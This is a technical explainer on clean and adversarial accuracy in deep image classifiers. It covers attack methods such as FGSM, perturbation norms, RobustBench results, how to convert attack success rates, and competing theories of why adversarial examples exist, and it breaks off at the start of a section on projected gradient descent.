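# Clean and adversarial accuracy in deep classifiers: the gap between them and how to report it

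## Clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the two gaps

Clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy both measure how often a classifier gives the right answer. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a deep classifier, f is a neural network with many layers, and training adjusts its parameters until it labels a set of example inputs well. Researchers then test the network on a separate test set of labelled inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs for which the network returns the true label y. Adversarial accuracy is the share for which it still returns y even when an adversary may change each input slightly. A network trained in the ordinary way can have clean accuracy above 90% and adversarial accuracy of zero.

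Most of the measurements come from three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as deer and trucks. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet has much larger images, and the usual version of the task has a thousand classes. CIFAR-10 is the one used most often in work on defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, and 118 of them were for CIFAR-10.

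### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested the seemingly safe assumption that a network that labels an image correctly will also correctly label any image that looks the same. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the change of smallest Euclidean length that made the network give x that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact search is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the change's size and the network's loss, which grows as the output moves away from the chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, the search found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, they altered unrelated photographs until AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled all of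 them "ostrich".

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than changes tailored to fool the network. One small network made no errors on its training images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Tailored changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. A test that used only random noise would therefore have missed the weakness almost entirely.

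A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss J would respond to a change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here δ is the change to the image and θ is the network's parameters. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one such step made a neural network mislabel 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, another network mislabelled 87.15%. The two values of ε are on different scales because Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images before attacking them, and any value of ε is hard to interpret without its units.

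### Defining accuracy under attack

Write ‖δ‖ for the size of a change and ε for the perturbation budget, the largest size that the attacker may use. Clean accuracy is then

P[f(x) = y]

and adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is

P[f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

The probability is over test inputs and their labels. The network must classify an input correctly for every change within the budget, so a single change that causes an error makes that input a failure. The allowed changes include leaving the input alone (δ = 0), so an input that the network already mislabels also counts as a failure. Adversarial accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

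Nobody can try every δ, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, notes that computing adversarial accuracy exactly is intractable in general and NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Published figures come from attacks that search for a harmful δ. Because a search can miss one, these figures are upper bounds on adversarial accuracy.

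*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial example. In "prediction change", the network's label for the altered input differs from its label for the original. In "error region", it differs from the true label of the altered input. In "corrupted instance", it differs from the true label of the original, which is the comparison in the formula above. The three definitions nearly coincide when the network is accurate and the change is small. They differ when the network was wrong about the original, or when the change is large enough to alter what the picture shows. Benchmark designers try to exclude such large changes by choosing budgets within which the true label should stay the same.

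### Norms and budgets

A norm reduces a change in thousands of numbers to one number. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels), so δ has 3,072 coordinates δᵢ. Three measures are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any coordinate, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ0 is the number of coordinates that change at all. It is not strictly a norm, though the literature treats it as one.

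Budgets such as 8/255 reflect how computers store images. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes one storage step 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight steps in either direction. A red value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, along with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets.

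Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small budgets on the grounds that the image format discards any change smaller than one storage step, so a classifier should not react to it. A budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight steps, which the format preserves. Its justification is the weaker one that the picture still shows the same thing.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allow different changes to an image, and neither set of changes contains the other. Adversarial accuracy under one norm therefore does not determine adversarial accuracy under the other. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values by the full 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Spread evenly, the ℓ2 budget changes each colour value by only 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale, but an attacker can also use it all on one value and shift that value by 127 steps,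 far more than the 8 steps allowed under the ℓ∞ budget.

The ℓ0 norm best suits attacks that alter very few pixels. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) examined changes to a single pixel and to small, carefully selected groups of pixels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest ℓ0 for tasks with binary features. They also note that the size of a change sometimes does not matter. Someone disguising malware, for example, can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still works. They call ℓp budgets a highly limited model of real threats but defend their use, arguing that a classifier that fails against these changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

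### What the attacker knows

A norm and a budget define what the attacker may do, but a full threat model also covers the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Adversarial accuracy, as defined above, assumes an untargeted attacker.

A white-box attacker has the network and all its parameters, and can compute the gradient that the fast gradient sign method needs. A black-box attacker lacks this access and, depending on the study, may submit a limited number of inputs and read the predicted probabilities, or see only the winning label. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around the lack of access by preparing altered inputs against their own network and then trying them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that MNIST digits altered to defeat a network with two hidden layers of 200 units produced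 a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 6.6%.

Adversarial accuracy depends on whether a harmful change exists within the budget, regardless of what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge does affect the estimate, because an attacker who knows less usually finds fewer harmful changes, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as cryptographers do with ciphers. They note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. The RobustBench figures below assume a fully white-box setting.

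### The robustness gap and the clean-accuracy cost

Papers on robustness discuss a "gap" or a "trade-off" in accuracy, and readers can easily take one subtraction for another. The robustness gap is one model's clean accuracy minus its own adversarial accuracy. Any input that survives every allowed change was also correct before the change, so the subtraction leaves exactly the inputs that the network labels correctly and that some allowed change can break:

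robustness gap = P[f(x) = y, and f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into its natural error, on unmodified inputs, and a boundary error, which equals the robustness gap. The boundary error is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches.

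RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 tests models mainly with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In the April 2026 copy, the undefended reference model, a WideResNet-28-10, has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% adversarial accuracy. Its robustness gap is the full 94.78 points because the attacks succeeded on every image it had classified correctly. The top entry, a larger WideResNet-94-16 whose training included 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy, a gap of 19.97 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. Out of every 10,000 test images, this model misclassifies 632 before any attack and another 1,997 under attack, which leaves 7,371 correct. Since the measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound, the true gap is at least 19.97 points.

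The clean-accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of an undefended reference model minus that of the robust model. For the top entry, measured against the undefended model in the same table, the drop is 94.78 − 93.68 = 1.10 points. A network with a drop of about one point may also have a gap of twenty points between its own clean and adversarial accuracy.

Other rows of the table show that neither clean nor adversarial accuracy is a good guide to the other. The last two columns here are differences between the accuracies.

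| RobustBench entry (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Robustness gap | Clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 | 0 (reference) |
| Rank 1, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 | 1.10 |
| Rank 18, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 29.80 | 1.09 |
| Rank 92, five-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 12.09 | 50.05 |
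| Rank 97, WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% | 93.53 | 0.99 |

The models at ranks 1, 18 and 97 have nearly the same drop in clean accuracy, about one point, but their robustness gaps range from 20 points to almost 94. The five-layer network has the smallest robustness gap in this selection, but it labels fewer than half of the unmodified images correctly. A model can have a small gap because it has little accuracy to lose, and a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has no robustness gap at all.

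The drop in clean accuracy has its own weakness because it depends on the reference model. The 1.10 points above come from comparing a very large network trained with synthetic data to a smaller one trained without it. Bunzel uses several references, including the best undefended CIFAR-10 result on record, 99.50%. Against that reference, the top entry's drop is 5.82 points, which Bunzel reports as a negative number because he subtracts in the other order. A drop reported without its reference model is hard to interpret, whereas interpreting the robustness gap requires knowing only the one model, the budget and the attack.

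### Converting an attack success rate

Papers about attacks often report a success rate and leave the adversarial accuracy for the reader to work out. The calculation depends on which inputs the authors counted. *RoMA* (2025), a study of tracing malware to the groups behind it, counts only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack:

success rate = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy

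which rearranges to

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

If a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on 95% of the correctly classified inputs, adversarial accuracy is 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 5%, which is correct only if clean accuracy is 100%.

Other papers calculate the attack's success rate over all inputs. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), on a framework for testing neural networks, divides the number of inputs that the network mislabels after the attack by the number of all inputs. Inputs that the network mislabeled from the start then normally add to the success rate, and adversarial accuracy is 1 − success rate. If a paper divides by all inputs but counts only labels that the attack turned from right to wrong, adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy − success rate. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack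 a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides successfully perturbed images by all images and describes the result as carrying the same information as robust accuracy. That holds only if the reader knows whether "successfully perturbed" includes images that were already misclassified.

Suppose that a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 855 of those, leaving 45 correct. Adversarial accuracy is 4.5%, but the attack's success rate depends on the definition. It is 95% as a share of the correctly labelled images, 95.5% if every wrong answer is counted over all images, and 85.5% if only the newly mislabelled images are counted over all images. Using the wrong formula to convert a success rate to adversarial accuracy gives an error that grows as clean accuracy falls. For a network with 60% clean accuracy, a reported success rate of 50%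 could mean an adversarial accuracy of 30%, 50% or 10% under the three definitions, respectively.

None of these formulas works for targeted attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a targeted adversarial example as one that receives the label the adversary chose, so an input that gets a different wrong label counts as a failed attack even though the classifier was wrong. Any converted figure also describes accuracy only under the attack used, which may be weak.

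*RobustBlack* (2024) uses the attack success rate because adversarial accuracy depends on both a model's resistance to attack and its clean accuracy, which differs between models. But the success rate can hide large differences in adversarial accuracy. In the RobustBench entries, attacks succeed on 27.0% of the images that the five-layer network labels correctly without an attack, compared with 31.8% for the rank 18 model. The five-layer network is more robust by this measure, although it labels only 32.64% of all images correctly under attack, while the rank 18 model labels 63.89% correctly.

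## Why benchmark accuracy says little about accuracy under attack

The undefended model on RobustBench can lose all of its clean accuracy under attack because clean accuracy is an average over inputs as they occur, while adversarial accuracy depends on the worst point near each input. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Clean accuracy is the probability that an input falls outside E. Adversarial accuracy is the probability that an input is more than a distance ε from E, provided the true label doesn't change within that distance. E can have very low probability even when almost every input is close to it.

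As an artificial example, suppose that inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that a classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 3.09. It errs on 0.1% of inputs, so its clean accuracy is 99.9%. A typical input has a Euclidean length of about 55. An attacker who can move each input by 5.42, about a tenth of that length, can push the first coordinate past 3.09 for 99% of inputs, which leaves an adversarial accuracy of 1%. No other classifier with the same error rate would do better on this data. The inputs this classifier gets wrong form a half-space, and a classical theorem about normal distributions states that, among all sets of a given probability, half-spaces have the least probability within any given distance of them.

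Some researchers have argued from such results that high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples unavoidable. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that these results cannot fully explain what happens in practice, because people do train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. Photographs are not normally distributed, and their classes may lie far enough apart to allow a robust boundary. The example shows only that high clean accuracy does not guarantee a useful level of adversarial accuracy. It does not explain why ordinary training produces networks with such low adversarial accuracy, for which there are several competing explanations.

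### How small changes add up in a linear classifier

The oldest of the answers considered here comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who began with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input coordinate xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total:

s(x) = w·x + b

If an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the score changes by

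w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

To raise a linear score w · x as much as possible, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε · sign(w). Moving every coordinate in the opposite direction lowers the score by the same amount. With n coordinates and an average absolute weight of m, the score shifts by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the change is ε for any number of coordinates.

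With n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and weights that all have size 0.05, an attack can shift the score by at most 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072 = 4.82. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 3 means 95% confidence in the correct class. The largest shift lowers that score to −1.82 and the confidence to 14%. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel. The typical shift would be 0.087, smaller by a factor of √3,072 ≈ 55, and the confidence would stay at about 95%. This cancellation is one reason random noise is a poor test of robustness.

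The dependence on dimension needs a qualification, because an image with more pixels also gives the classifier more evidence. Suppose that every pixel value has mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, and that the classifier weights all pixels equally. Then, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

clean accuracy = Φ(μ√n / σ)

adversarial accuracy = Φ((μ − ε)√n / σ).

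With n = 3,072, μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, clean accuracy is 98.7%, but adversarial accuracy at ε = 8/255 is about one in a million. If μ were 0.05, both accuracies would exceed 99.99%. With many dimensions, faint signals can add up to an accurate classifier, but the attacker can reverse them only if ε is larger than μ, the signal in each coordinate.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed this kind of collapse on real data. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified digits and 99% after a change of ε = 0.25 per pixel. Because this classifier is linear, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible change, so the remaining 1% is the exact adversarial accuracy rather than an upper bound.

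### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. Engineers choose components such as rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, partly because nearly linear components are easy to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along the direction of their attack on one image of a digit, the network's scores changed in straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This was evidence against the earlier view that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets of the input space.

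Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that different classifiers gave. When a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. Goodfellow and colleagues took the high agreement to suggest that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, although they accepted that this did not explain every shared mistake. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks helped little, as attacks on the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate. Averaging should have helped more if the networks' weaknesses were unrelated.

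Later work disputes how linear these networks are along the path an attacker takes. A network of rectified linear units divides the input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an input to its adversarial counterpart and found that the two ends lie in different regions and that the line crosses more region boundaries than lines in random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems too strong if the assumption is only that the network is approximately linear, because a line can cross many boundaries while the slope changes little at each. Ilyas and colleagues also object that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are no more robust.

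A larger difficulty is that the linear argument explains how, for given weights, a small change can have a large effect on the output, but not why training produces such weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate a function that resists attack, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one. One proposed explanation is overfitting. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, suggest that the boundary between classes extends beyond the region where the data lie and can run very close to that region. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training set, might then help. Ilyas and colleagues reject this explanation on the basis of their main experiment.

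### Features that predict well and break easily

Each pixel in the example with μ = 0.01 is a poor guide to the class, but it is a real one. Ilyas and colleagues propose that photographs contain many patterns of this kind and that networks become vulnerable by learning them. In their framework a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

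E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each input:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Each faint pixel is a useful but non-robust feature, meaning that it correlates positively with the label on clean inputs but not under attack. Its correlation with the label is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 before the attack and (0.01 − 0.0314)/0.25 ≈ −0.09 after it, so the attacker has turned weak evidence for the right class into stronger evidence for the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards correlation with the label, so it does not favor an animal's ears over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

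To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every image looks mislabelled. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they then picked a target class and altered the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigned it to that class. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

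They ran one version of the experiment with a target class drawn at random for each image, and another in which the target was always the next class in the list, so that every altered picture of one class received the same wrong label. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet images in nine broad groups, with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
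|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear because its groups are unequal in size. Dogs account for 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if the test images kept those proportions.

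The next-class result on CIFAR-10 is the most striking because the visible content of every training image is paired with the label of the next class, which is wrong. A network that learned only from that content would mislabel almost every test image as the next class. The new network gave 43.7% of the test images their correct label and 16.2% the next-class label, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in unaltered photographs. Random labels give a less clean test because the alteration can make visible features correlate slightly with the target label. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a small part of the accuracy can come from this correlation.

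A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with alterations designed to fool a robust network, which relies less on fragile patterns. The new network, trained with next-class labels, gave only 5.8% of test images their correct label and 65.5% the next-class label. This time it had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried instead to remove the fragile patterns from the data. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's own loss. To rebuild each training image, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activity in this network's last hidden layer as the original image did. They gave each rebuilt image the original's label and trained a new network on the rebuilt images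 in the ordinary way. For comparison, they also rebuilt the images using a standard network.

| Images used for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

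The two networks trained on rebuilt images differ by about two points in clean accuracy and by 47 points in adversarial accuracy at the smaller budget. Longer and different attacks reduced the higher of the two adversarial accuracies by no more than two points. Both networks were trained the same way, so the difference came from the images. The robustness originated in the network used to shape the images, which had been adversarially trained. That network's own adversarial accuracy at the smaller budget was 82.48%, so a large part of its robustness was lost in the transfer.

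The theory could also explain why transfer attacks work. If two networks have learned the same fragile patterns from similar data, a change that reverses those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally.

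The relabelling experiment shows that useful fragile patterns exist and that networks use them, but it doesn't show what share of successful attacks depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues say that their evidence does not prove that all adversarial examples exploit useful patterns. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed changes that fool one network without transferring to others, and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of trained weights.

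### Superposition as a rival explanation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) observes that the feature theory explains vulnerability purely in terms of the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look instead at how a network stores what it has learned. Like much research on the inner workings of networks, they assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer with n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

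The overlap causes interference. When feature i is active with strength aᵢ, feature j appears to be active by

aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩,

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two directions and the brackets denote their dot product. A network can learn to subtract a small constant that cancels the usual amount of interference. An attacker can exceed that amount by activating many overlapping features together. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.2. Each adds only 0.02 to the target, but together they add 1.0. A subtracted constant of 0.3 would cancel the interference from ten such features and be overwhelmed by 50. The arithmetic is that of the linear argument, moved from pixels to features inside the network, and Gorton and Lewis argue that the errors then build up from layer to layer.

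Gorton and Lewis's best evidence comes from a toy network that compresses 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more superposition the network uses. They trained 30 such networks at different levels of rarity and attacked them with input changes one tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making the toy networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced the number of features they packed into each dimension, and in one comparison the non-robust network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

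Changing the rarity of the features also changes the data on which the networks are attacked. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this but expect it to hide the effect rather than create it. They also report that robust toy networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition does not fully explain robustness even in the setting built to study it.

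The evidence from real networks is less direct. Nobody can yet count all the features in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. They expected it to make larger errors where there is more superposition. On versions of ResNet18 adversarially trained with different budgets, it made smaller errors on the more robust ones. In the last stage of ResNet18, a clean image activated 126 features on average. A strong attack that takes many small steps raised the count to 351, while the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. These are the figures behind a plot that Gorton and Lewis corrected in September 2025, after a bug had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images.

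The ResNet18 results are consistent with both superposition and the feature theory. If adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, and an autoencoder should reconstruct its activations more easily. The relabelling experiment is also consistent with both theories, since Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes encode interfering combinations of useful computations, which a second network could learn from. A decisive test would change the amount of superposition in a real classifier without changing its training data, then measure its adversarial accuracy, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause, and possibly the main one.

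### Whether better benchmark scores predict robustness

These theories explain how a highly accurate network can be fragile, but they do not settle whether more accurate networks tend to be more or less robust. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested this on 18 undefended ImageNet models. The oldest was AlexNet from 2012, with 56.9% clean accuracy, and the most accurate was NASNet from 2017, with 82.7%. They drew 1,000 test images, excluded those a model already mislabelled, and searched for the smallest change to each remaining image that would make the model give it a chosen wrong label.

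The attacks in their main comparison succeeded on nearly every image for every model, so a success rate could not have separated the models. The size of the change could. For the ℓ∞ norm, Su and colleagues fitted the formula

average change = [2.9 · ln(1 − clean accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻².

The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Each halving of the error rate lowers the change needed by about 0.02. Su and colleagues concluded that improving accuracy had reduced robustness. They found a similar pattern with the ℓ2 norm. They also found it on the 327 images that all 18 models labelled correctly, so the models did not differ merely because they were tested on different images.

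The formula has a serious limitation because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 models, those on the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model beats it on both accuracy and robustness. Higher accuracy must come with lower robustness along such a frontier, since a model that was worse on both would be excluded. The downward slope therefore follows from the choice of models, although the logarithmic shape is a finding. MobileNet-0.50-160, one of the other twelve models, had only 59.1% clean accuracy and was still one of the easiest to attack. Su and colleagues also found that models from the same family of architectures had similar robustness whatever their size. In 2018, then, the best combinations of accuracy and robustness appeared to be limited, but clean accuracy alone was a poor guide to where a model stood below that limit.

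A smaller comparison in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) suggests the opposite. It covers four undefended architectures on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The attack budget of 0.25 was small enough that all four kept a substantial part of their accuracy.

| Undefended model on ImageNet100 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 57.48% |
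| VGG-16 | 82.52% | 41.36% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 51.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 45.92% |

Of the four models, VGG-16 has the second-highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy under attack, 16 points below a model with almost the same clean accuracy. The other three rank in the same order on both measures. Four models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The same paper also includes a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of this size. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%, almost the same as the undefended version's, but its adversarial accuracy was 73.60%, nearly 28 points higher.

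Large pretrained classifiers are also hard to compare because they do not all produce ImageNet labels in the same way. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) evaluates 15 model families on ImageNet, including CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ConvNeXt. CLIP matches an image against phrases such as "a photo of a [class name]" and received no additional training for the task. DINOv1 was not designed to classify ImageNet images, so the researchers froze it and trained a single linear layer on top. Clean accuracy across these models therefore depends partly on how well the phrases or the extra layer work. A correlation with adversarial accuracy would mix that effect with those of architecture and training data.

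Three of the CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench compared earlier, at ranks 1, 18 and 97, have almost the same clean accuracy as the rank 16 model. The last column gives the lowest adversarial accuracy from any recorded attack.

| RobustBench entry | Clean accuracy | Best-known adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Rank 16, WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 64.20% |
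| Rank 18, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Rank 97, WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% |

The clean accuracies span 0.11 points, or 11 images out of 10,000. Sampling error for a test set of this size is about 0.24 points, so the four models are indistinguishable on clean images. The rank 97 model, whose designers intended it to be robust, has the highest clean accuracy of the four. Someone who knows only that a CIFAR-10 classifier is 93.7% accurate cannot tell whether it would withstand attack on three images in four or on almost none.

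These four models cannot show whether clean and adversarial accuracy are correlated, because they were chosen for their matching clean accuracies and measuring a correlation requires both quantities to vary substantially. Nor is the rank 97 model evidence that higher clean accuracy lowers robustness.

The full leaderboard has a wide range of clean accuracies, and parts of it suggest a positive relationship between clean and adversarial accuracy. The ten highest-ranked models average 93.5% clean accuracy, compared with 86.0% for those at ranks 70 to 79. The last five entries don't fit this pattern, since they average 91.9% clean accuracy but have adversarial accuracies of at most 1.35%. Additional training data probably explains the positive relationship where it appears. Croce and colleagues note that such data gives a clear advantage in both kinds of accuracy, and many of the highest-ranked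 models used millions of extra images.

The leaderboard is also a selected sample. Most entries come from papers that proposed a defence, and Croce and colleagues exclude some kinds of model that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as those with random components. A correlation among these entries would describe published defences and could be quite different among the undefended classifiers that most people use. Adding many undefended models at the same budget would not help, because nearly all their adversarial accuracies would be close to zero, leaving almost no variation for clean accuracy to predict. A study of ordinary classifiers needs a measure that varies among them, such as the smallest successful change that Su and colleagues recorded or accuracy at a much smaller budget. It also needs models that differ in accuracy for known reasons, so that the effect of extra data or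 a change of architecture is not mistaken for an effect of accuracy itself.

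## How attacks estimate adversarial accuracy, and why estimates come out too high

Measured adversarial accuracies are upper bounds because attacks can miss changes that would make the network misclassify an image. If an attack finds such a change, anyone can confirm it by running the network on the altered image, but if the attack fails, such a change may still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

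If an image counts as correct only when it survives both attacks, running a second attack can lower the upper bound on adversarial accuracy but never raise it. Averaging accuracy over attacks, by contrast, lets a weak attack raise the estimate. If one attack leaves 80% of the images correct and another leaves 20%, the average is 50%, although adversarial accuracy cannot exceed 20%. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. Only a mathematical proof can bound adversarial accuracy from below, so how close a published estimate is to the true value depends on how thoroughly the attacks searched for adversarial examples.

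### Projected gradient descent

For several years the usual search was projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y))]

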